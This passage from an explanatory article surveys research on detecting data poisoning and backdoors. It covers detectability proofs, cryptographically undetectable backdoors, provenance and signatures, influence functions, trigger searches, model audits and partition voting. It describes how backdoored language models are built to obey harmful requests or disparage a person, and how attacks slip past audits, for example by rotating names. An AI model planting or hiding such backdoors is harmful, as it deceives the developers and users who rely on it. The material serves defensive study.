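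Extra sensors would help if the engineers knew exactly how each reading depended on the machine's state, because a false reading would then contradict the others. Without that knowledge, the problem remains even if there are extra sensors and the engineers know that the attacker can reach only a few. Shinohara and colleagues instead rely on some records that the attacker can't reach. Under certain conditions, these records and fresh measurements from the running machine are enough to reconstruct the original readings exactly.

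The result means that no program can be certain from the data alone whether anyone tampered with it. The example also shows that harm depends on how someone uses a dataset, since the same file would produce a good controller for machine A and a bad one for machine B.

The proof covers only linear systems, but the basic logic applies to any data that an honest source could have produced. An honest rater could have chosen a flipped label, an honest writer could have suggested the McDonald's dinner party, and honest writers could, in principle, have put the same invented word in 100 film reviews. The proof does not account for how likely each explanation is, so a developer may still be able to make a good guess without being certain. A developer can reject the film reviews with very little risk of being wrong. Probabilities are of little use for the flipped label or the dinner party, because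 honest people produce such things all the time.

### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) seem to prove that data poisoning can be detected. They consider attacks that change how a classifier labels certain inputs, and show that a statistical test can detect the change. To run the test, the developer needs clean reference data as well as the suspect dataset.

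They assume that the clean dataset is exchangeable, which means that every order of its examples is equally probable. A shuffled deck has this property even though its cards are not independent, since if the first card is the ace of spades, no later card can be. This assumption is much weaker than assuming we know what clean photographs look like.

The test uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single answer. For a picture *x* and a possible label *y*, a score *A* measures how badly the pair fits the dataset. The program then calculates

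$$p(x,y)=\frac{\text{number of examples that fit at least as badly as }(x,y)}{n+1}$$

where the count includes the pair itself and the *n* examples in the dataset. The label is plausible if this value is greater than a threshold *ε*. When the data is exchangeable, the set of plausible labels contains the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*.

The developer calculates one set of labels from the clean dataset and another from the suspect dataset. If the two sets have no label in common, the test flags the picture. For two independent clean datasets, both sets contain the correct label with probability at least (1 − *ε*)². With *ε* at 0.05, the test would therefore flag a picture by mistake at most 9.75% of the time.

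An effective attack changes which labels are plausible for an input. In the paper's example, an attacker wants a classifier to label military jets as airliners when the picture contains a small magenta square. "Airliner" is not a plausible label for such a picture given the clean data, but it is the only plausible label given the poisoned data.

The theorem follows quite directly from the definition of an effective attack, which requires the attacker's label to be implausible before the poisoning and the only plausible one afterward. The sets of plausible labels before and after an effective attack therefore have nothing in common. The proof is still useful because it applies however the attacker made the poison, even if the attacker had unlimited computing power. But in general it guarantees only that the test does better than guessing, and a test that was right 51% of the time would satisfy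 that.

In experiments, the test did far better than that. Esfandiari and colleagues added small patches to pictures in CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign pictures. They ran the test on 500 new pictures with the patch and 500 without it. The table shows the results with *ε* at 0.05.

| Dataset | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Poisoned pictures missed | Clean pictures flagged |
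|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

As the theory predicts, the test missed fewer poisoned pictures when the attack was more effective. It also worked against Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters some training pictures so that the classifier mislabels a different, unaltered picture. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. With a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of the poisoned pictures and had a false-positive rate of 3%.

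These results came under unusually favorable conditions, because the clean dataset in the patch experiments was the suspect dataset before it was poisoned. A developer who had both could compare the files and list the altered pictures without training a model. The test would be more valuable if the clean data came from somewhere else, but then innocent differences between the two sources could cause false alarms. The researchers also don't know how much clean data the test needs.

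Applying the test to instruction data would be difficult. The test compares labels from a fixed list, while a language model can answer with any text. The developer also has to test inputs that contain the trigger. Suspect examples usually contain it, but in the Winter Soldier experiment it appeared nowhere in the data. The paper's definition also covers changes to existing examples but not the addition of new ones. Esfandiari and colleagues defend this omission partly by arguing that a dataset that suddenly grew would look suspicious. Shared instruction datasets often grow and merge, so growth would hardly stand out there.

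### Do the two results conflict?

The detectability theorem is consistent with the claim that a trigger is just another feature, because the clean dataset supplies the kind of information that Khaddaj and colleagues say every defense needs. Suppose a developer has a clean version of ImageNet without cats in hats. A classifier trained on it would probably recognize a dog in a hat, while one trained on the poisoned version might call it a cat, and the test would flag the picture. If the clean version contained just as many cats in hats, both classifiers would make the same mistake and the test would find nothing. The test would also miss the tennis-ball weakness, because it is already in the clean data.

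The two papers also address different questions. The hat example concerns whether anyone planted the pictures. The test by Esfandiari and colleagues can detect that a model trained on the suspect data would behave differently, but not why. A new edition of a dataset could produce the same result if it corrected thousands of wrong labels.

Esfandiari and colleagues argue that a poisoned dataset as a whole can't pass for an independent clean one, but they acknowledge that they did not rule out that each poisoned example, taken alone, follows the same distribution as the clean ones. They suggest that a clean-label attack like *Poison Frogs* might achieve this, so that only the order or frequency of the examples would be wrong. Similarly, if a deck of cards has six aces, all taken from genuine decks, nobody could find the fault by examining one card. An inspector would have to think to count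 the aces and know that a normal deck has four.

Aden-Ali and colleagues selected preference pairs from public datasets. There may be no answer to whether any one of these pairs is poison, but a method such as SALVE can still find evidence in the whole collection.

### Staying hidden or surviving repair

An imperfect detector is still useful if attackers can avoid it only by making their attacks weaker. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports such a trade-off in image models. Planting more poisoned images makes a backdoor more likely to survive attempts to repair the model, but also easier to detect.

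Detection here means deciding whether a finished model contains a backdoor. The detector receives the model and some trusted pictures, but not the training data. It searches for a pattern that changes the suspect model's answers but not those of a repaired copy. The reported score is the probability that the detector rates a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

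Five poisoned pictures among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 69% and a detection score of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 20, the attack almost always worked, but the detection score rose to 0.80. On ImageNet, 4,000 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 93% and a detection score of 0.96.

To repair a model, the researchers trained it further on trusted pictures to push its internal representation away from the old one. Using trusted data equal to 1% of CIFAR-10, they cut the success rate of each of the six published attacks they tested to 4% or less, while accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points. For ImageNet, they needed 2.5%. An attack too small to detect may therefore be easy to remove, but the developer would have to repair every model, including those that looked clean.

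Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed an attack that withstood the repair, but their detector found it easily. They found no data poisoning attack that was both robust and undetectable, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exists. The study covers image models in which the planted behavior is a wrong label, but an opinion planted in a language model may be harder to detect or remove.

Attackers who controlled the training process did better. Their backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and its detection score was at most 0.66.

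### When the trainer is dishonest

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it from every efficient test. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loan applications. The model is accurate, but the company can tell a customer how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

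"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways a company could hide a backdoor in a model it trains for a bank to screen loan applications. In the first, the model contains a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The bank could not find an application that set off the backdoor, however many it tried, unless it could forge a signature. In the second, the company uses honest data and the normal training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even if the bank examined the training data and every weight in the model, it could not tell the model from an honest one without solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The proof for the second method covers only simple networks with one hidden layer.

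The proof of this result requires an attacker who controls more than the dataset, so it is not a claim about poisoned datasets. The training data can be entirely clean, in which case a perfect dataset scanner would correctly find nothing. A developer who downloads a dataset and trains a model with their own software and random numbers is not exposed to this attack.

Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable. They base this on a method that looks for statistical traces of poison inside a network. That is weak support, because the method hardly helped in two of the eight settings where Khaddaj and colleagues tested it. In those two, the classifiers still recognized less than 14% of pictures with the trigger. So neither the theorem nor this remark shows whether poison in a dataset can be undetectable.

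### The limits of detecting malicious code

Malware detection has its own impossibility proof, and registries scan packages anyway. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. Suppose a detector could correctly classify any program as a virus or not. An attacker could then write a program that ran the detector on itself, spread if it was classified as not a virus, and did nothing otherwise. The detector would be wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist.

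Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same conclusion by another route. Evans takes any program, stops it from changing other files, and adds code at the end that infects one. The combined program is a virus only if the original part finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do. *Metamorphism* (2026) recounts Cohen's similar result that no program can always tell whether another is an altered version of a given virus, so signature matching can't be perfect either.

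Scanning can still be useful because these proofs concern a detector that is never wrong about any possible program. Cohen pointed out that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, and suggested accepting some false alarms and missed viruses to catch many others. A registry can also hold back a package that its scanner can't analyze, without deciding whether it is malicious. Judging by the npm benchmark, most attackers don't write programs designed to confuse a detector.

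It is reasonable to dismiss the limits on detecting poison in the same way when the trigger is something like an invented word, which simple filters find despite the theory. The dinner-party answer is different, because whether it is poison depends on why someone put it there, and no amount of computing would settle that. Whether a program copies itself is a fact about the program, even if a detector can't always work it out in advance. Evans notes that real computers have finite memory, so in theory someone with an astronomical amount of time could settle even Turing's problem for those machines.

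Code can be ambiguous too. As Evans says, a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages could be malware, an ad blocker or a compromise the user has accepted. But a reviewer can at least see what the program does and ask its publisher why. A reviewer who reads one training example doesn't know why someone wrote it or what it will do to a model.

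## What can be checked besides the text of the examples?

A developer who can't judge training examples by reading them can check where the data came from, estimate how each example changed a trained model, or test the model itself. Some training methods also limit the harm from poison that nobody has found.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A hash, the short code that scanners use to recognize known malware, can also show whether a file has changed. If a publisher posts a dataset's hash on its website, anyone who downloads the file can compute its hash and compare the two. This doesn't help if an attacker can change both the file and the posted hash.

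A digital signature solves that problem. The publisher uses a secret signing key to compute a code from the file's hash, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key. Someone who used one of the leaked Hugging Face keys that Ayrey found to alter a dataset could not sign the new version without the owner's signing key too.

A provenance record describes how a file was made, such as which source code and build system produced a package. An attestation is a signed statement of such facts. For a dataset, the record could list the source of each example, who wrote or labeled it, and every later change.

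Hashes are particularly useful for datasets that consist of web links, since anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the content behind its links. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, reports that controlling enough of a dataset to poison it can cost about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. If the dataset's makers publish a hash of each original file, developers can discard every download that doesn't match.

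### What software registries have adopted

With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells the registry which automated build process may release a package, so nobody has to store a long-lived access token that an attacker could steal. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used this method, accounting for over 20% of the files uploaded in the past year. Attestations came with 17% of uploads. Most maintainers probably did not separately choose to provide them, because Sigstore, the signing project behind the attestations, made them the default for projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool.

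PyPI also tries to protect publishers' accounts. More than 52% of active users have a second login step that resists phishing. PyPI regularly checks for expired domains, because someone who buys the domain of a maintainer's email address could receive the account's password-reset emails.

Reports from outsiders are still important. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, it did this with one full-time safety employee, a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters. A team this small can work that fast partly because reporters can point to the harmful code, which someone reporting the dinner-party answer as poison would have no equivalent for.

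### Accurate records of malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a software project on npm. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), all of them carried valid attestations that named the correct source repository and build process. (SLSA is a framework that grades how well build systems protect the software they produce.) The attestations were accurate because the attackers had run their own code inside TanStack's real build process. Three weeks later, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's account and published at least 32 infected packages with valid provenance, according to Unit 42, a security research team.

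Stricter build rules would have prevented part of this. SLSA's third level requires a platform to isolate builds from one another and from the signing keys, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only the second level. The second level is still useful because an impostor can't produce a record that points to someone else's repository. An independent group can also rebuild a package from its source code and compare the result with the published version. That would expose tampering during the build, but not malicious code already in the source.

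Provenance is only one layer of defense for a package. The TanStack and Red Hat packages still contained malware that a scanner could look for regardless of who had signed them, whereas a poisoned dataset may contain nothing for a scanner to find.

### A signed dataset poisoned by its author

Suppose a company collects 52,000 training examples from 50 freelance writers, who each supply 1,040. A restaurant chain secretly pays one of them to promote it, and that writer mentions the chain in 520 answers. Each writer signs their own work, the company signs the finished dataset, and a log records every step.

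A developer who downloads the dataset finds that the hash matches, the signatures are valid and the log is complete. These checks correctly show that the writer wrote those answers and that nobody has changed them since.

The log does make other checks easier. The chain appears in only 1% of the dataset but in half of this writer's answers, so a developer who compared the writers might notice it. If someone discovers the poison later, the log also shows which other datasets contain the same person's work. But an attacker could spread the answers over several false names, and even a verified name reveals little about intent. For example, the newcomer who took over event-stream had made useful contributions first.

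A provenance log is less helpful when the harm comes from the choice of examples. In the selection attack by Aden-Ali and colleagues, the log would correctly trace every preference pair to its public source. It would also have to include the program that selected the pairs, so that a developer could rerun the program and investigate why it selected them.

### What governments ask of dataset users

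In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA, two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom ask developers to verify hashes, sign datasets (including those for training from human feedback), and record every change in a signed log that nobody can rewrite. They also urge developers to require dataset providers to certify formally that the data contains no known compromised material. The company in the example could honestly certify this, since it doesn't know about the restaurant chain's payment.

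The agencies also recommend anomaly detection, but they acknowledge that filtering the data of the largest models is "a best-effort endeavor". Another suggestion is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. This may weaken an attack like Phantom Transfer, but it probably wouldn't help much against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, which clean data hardly weakened.

In March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries released further guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It points out that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication, and advises developers to quarantine outside data on an isolated system and scan it for malicious content and poison before use. Isolation protects against malware in the files, but quarantine protects against poison only if the scan detects it.

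### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Influence functions estimate how a model would have differed if one example had been missing from its training data. Measuring this directly for 50,000 examples would take 50,000 training runs, so the method uses an approximation. For a training example *z* and a test example *q*, removing *z* changes the model's loss on *q* by about

$$\Delta L(q)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

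where *N* is the number of training examples. The gradients ∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*L*(*q*) describe how the loss on each example changes as the weights change. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data holds the weights in place. If the result is positive, the model would be worse at *q* without *z*, so *z* helped the model learn that answer.

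*H* has one row and one column for every weight, so an exact calculation is impossible for a large model. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026) used an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion weights.

Li repeated Wan and colleagues' "James Bond" attack, using a small model. Of the 50,000 training examples, 1,000 were poisoned ones that mentioned the name and were falsely labeled as positive. Li estimated each example's influence on a set of test sentences, then reversed the meaning of those sentences by adding words such as "Sorry, NOT" and estimated it again. A normal example's influence should reverse too. If it stays strong and unchanged, the example may have taught the model to react to the name regardless of the meaning.

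This test flagged 653 examples, and only 23 of them were poisoned. Choosing 653 at random would have found about 13. The method worked much better when Li combined six ways of rewording the test sentences, but that experiment used only 1,000 examples, about 33 of them poisoned. One version caught all the poisoned examples, and 66% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. A stricter version caught 91% of the poisoned examples and raised no false alarms.

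Li removed the 50 examples that the first version flagged, or 5% of the data, and retrained the model. The share of texts that it classified as positive returned to about the level of a clean model. But the poison had not changed that share much. In tests of the model trained on the larger dataset, the poison raised the average share from 62.1% to 64.4%, and by no more than 12 percentage points on any task.

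Li's experiments relied on some prior knowledge of the attack, although Li describes the method as needing none. For the experiment on 50,000 examples, Li chose the 100 test sentences with the most poison keywords, which a developer who didn't know the trigger could not do. Reversing a sentence's sentiment also makes sense only if the developer suspects that the attack concerns sentiment.

A second experiment, on math problems, used ordinary test questions. Li poisoned 1% of the training data so that the model would answer "James Bond always wins" when a problem mentioned James Bond. Of the 100 most suspicious examples, 15 were poisoned. After Li removed all 100 and retrained, the planted answer disappeared. The training set has about 7,500 problems, so roughly 60 poisoned ones must have remained, and it isn't clear why they no longer had an effect.

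Other results are mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions detected poisoned examples well when a dataset contained one trigger, but became much less accurate as the number of triggers rose. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of examples, remained more accurate. For image models, *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that applying influence functions directly failed to identify the poison.

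Influence functions are most useful for finding where a bad answer came from, so someone has to notice the answer first. A developer whose model keeps recommending McDonald's could use one of those recommendations as *q* and look for the examples that contributed most to it. Influence functions are less suited to the selection attacks, in which there may be no single pair that stands out.

### Searching a model for its trigger

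A model audit looks for planted behavior in the finished model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, to measure how well an auditor can find the trigger. The planted behaviors were obeying harmful requests, labeling harmful requests as safe, writing in a hostile tone, and disparaging a particular person.

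The auditor in this study can examine the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The simplest method was the most successful. It inserts about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into about 150 test prompts and ranks them by how often they produce the behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found it.

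These conditions favored the auditor, because the real trigger was always among the candidates and the program inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. Longer triggers would also be far harder to find this way, because 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token phrases. However, some of the failures involved backdoors that hardly worked.

False alarms were common because many random tokens also made some of the poisoned models misbehave. On a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, the typical random token got the model to obey 53% of harmful requests. On a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so although the real trigger ranked first, its rank did not distinguish it from random tokens. Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning can make a model easier to mislead in general. They argue that such a model is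 suspicious anyway, and a developer might reasonably refuse to use it, though a model can also be easy to mislead without being poisoned.

A model's refusal of a request depends strongly on certain weights. In the same study, real triggers weakened this dependence, while most of the random tokens that merely confused the model did not. Filtering the candidates by this measure removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones.

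In the attack on a particular person, the model wrote negative things whenever that person came up, with no trigger word. Hughes and colleagues consider this the hardest attack in the collection to detect. An auditor who didn't already suspect the name would have no reason to try it. But some topic triggers may be easier to find than the attacker intended. One model learned a backdoor from various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it.

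### Searching a model for planted content

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) introduces an audit for poison without a trigger, like the poems about Guatemala from *PoisonForge*. The auditor has access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and starts with a list of 141 tasks.

To begin with, the audit finds the tasks on which the two models differ most. It gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities *p* and *q* that they assign to the next token, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence

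$$D=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the KL divergence. *D* is 0 if the models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. The audit averages it over up to 30 prompts per task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

It then collects 90 answers per task from each model and looks for words or short phrases that the base model never used. If one of them appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the audit reports poison. In one case it found "guatemala" in 87% of a model's poems.

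Sun and colleagues tested 108 poisoned Llama and 108 poisoned Qwen models. The audit named the correct task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the others contained weak poison. Of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, the audit succeeded on 45. The audit also flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model had learned during fine-tuning to write "make sure" in its summaries.

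The audit depends heavily on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Checking every task instead of the top three wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The audit also did worse when the training data was more varied. In a test with 12 poisoned models, it identified the correct task for 8 when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most 2 when it covered 40 or 100. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to 8, but generating the answers took about three times as much compute.

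Planted content can also be too ordinary to stand out. Two models that put "birds" in most of their poems went undetected because the base model writes about birds too. In another test, an attack that rotated among five names for the same target succeeded more than 60% of the time, but no single name appeared often enough to be flagged. A bias with no fixed wording, such as the habit of recommending meat, would probably go undetected for the same reason.

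An audit designed for one kind of poison may not work for another. Sun and colleagues ran a published trigger-finding scanner on 18 of their poisoned models, and it flagged none of them.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model with a set of tools and chooses what to test. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an agent the training data, the fine-tuned model and the original model. The agent audited each of eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones 20 times. With the full set of tools, it detected 56.2% of the malicious cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. The false-positive rate is based on only 100 audits of harmless models, so it represents a single false alarm.

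The agent built by Egler and colleagues detected subliminal learning least often. Audits of Phantom Transfer models had similar difficulty. SALVE, which searches a dataset for a hidden instruction, may be better suited to such cases. Egler and colleagues also told their agent to look for safety problems, such as answering dangerous requests, so a model that promoted a restaurant would probably pass.

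### Training separate models and taking a vote

A developer can also limit what poison can do without finding it. One method splits the training data into *k* parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each, and gives the answer that most of the models choose. A fixed rule based on an example's own content decides which part it belongs to, so adding one poisoned example affects only one part, and at most one vote. If the winning answer has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up has *n*<sub>2</sub>, then *m* added examples cannot change the result as long as

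$$m<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

An attacker can erase the winner's lead by changing only half that many votes, because each changed vote takes one from the winner and can give one to the runner-up. Suppose a developer splits 52,000 examples into 100 parts of 520, trains a model on each part, and has the models vote on whether a film review is positive. If the vote is 70 to 30 for no, 19 poisoned examples can't change the answer, whatever they contain, because the vote would at worst become 51 to 49, but 20 could produce a tie.

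The guarantee would not cover an attack with 100 poisoned examples, since about 63 of the 100 models would receive at least one of them. The attack might still fail, because most of those models would receive only one or two, which may well be too few to teach a trigger.

The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi introduced the method for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, they could guarantee that nine added examples would not change the results for half of the test pictures, but accuracy was only about 70%, while an ordinary classifier exceeds 90%. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had instead calculated a limit on the total damage that poison could do after a filter had removed outliers.

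Pei, Jia and colleagues adapted voting to text in *TextGuard* (2023). They divide the words of each training text among the models, so a short trigger reaches only a minority of them. Their guarantee covers text classification, where the models choose from a fixed list of labels.

Voting on free text is harder, because 100 models asked for a poem will write 100 different poems. The models could vote on each token in turn, but every answer would then require running all 100. If someone has poisoned the whole dataset, as in Phantom Transfer, every part contains poison and the guarantee does not apply.

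A developer could split the data by publisher instead of by example. The Amazon team's 17 source datasets would give 17 models, and a malicious publisher could change only one vote, however many poisoned examples it supplied. With a result of 12 votes to 5, three malicious publishers could not change the answer. But datasets on different subjects produce models with different skills, which would often disagree even if none were poisoned. Datasets also include material from one another, so one poisoned source could end up in the training data of several models.

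The 2026 guidance suggests using such disagreements as a warning and investigating a dataset if models trained with it answer very differently from the rest. It adds that this method takes more resources and may not be practical when the risk is low. Training methods that tolerate wrong preference labels also limit harm without finding the poison, but they need only one model.

### What the checks cost

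The table compares these checks with a package scan. The figures for influence functions, the trigger search and the vote are calculated from the numbers above or the published running times.

| Check | Approximate cost | What it can detect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog scan | Under 3 seconds per package | Malicious code |
| Hash or signature | One pass through the file | Changes after publication |
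| Influence functions, six rewordings (Li) | 14 seconds per example on a small model | Examples behind a suspected behavior |
| Trigger search (Hughes and colleagues) | 3.6 million model answers per behavior | Triggers of one token |
| Localize-and-Detect (Sun and colleagues) | 7 minutes on one graphics processor, plus the base model's answers | Repeated content in a listed task |
| Auditing agent, simple version (Egler and colleagues) | $1 per audit | Unsafe behavior |
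| Vote among 100 models | 100 models run for every answer | Poison in a limited number of examples |

At 14 seconds per example, influence functions would take more than eight days to check 52,000 examples on one processor, and about four years to check the Amazon team's 9 million. Checking with larger models would take longer. When Li tried a model with 1.1 billion weights, the full method needed too much memory. A simpler version caught all the poison but flagged about 85% of the data.

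Audits that test a whole model at once take little time and money. For a model trained on 52,000 examples, a seven-minute audit takes less than a hundredth of a second per example, which is far faster than any package scanner. The simple version of the auditing agent costs less than 1% of the $120 that Egler and colleagues spent on an average fine-tuning run. It is also much less accurate than the full version, detecting only 20.3% of the malicious cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. Running ten audits and having another agent review them raised the detection rate to 50.7%, but cost at least ten times as much.

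A developer has to pay to train a model before any of these audits can begin. A registry can scan a package once and share the result with everyone who installs it. An audit result applies only to the model tested, so the next developer who downloads the same dataset has to train and audit their own model.
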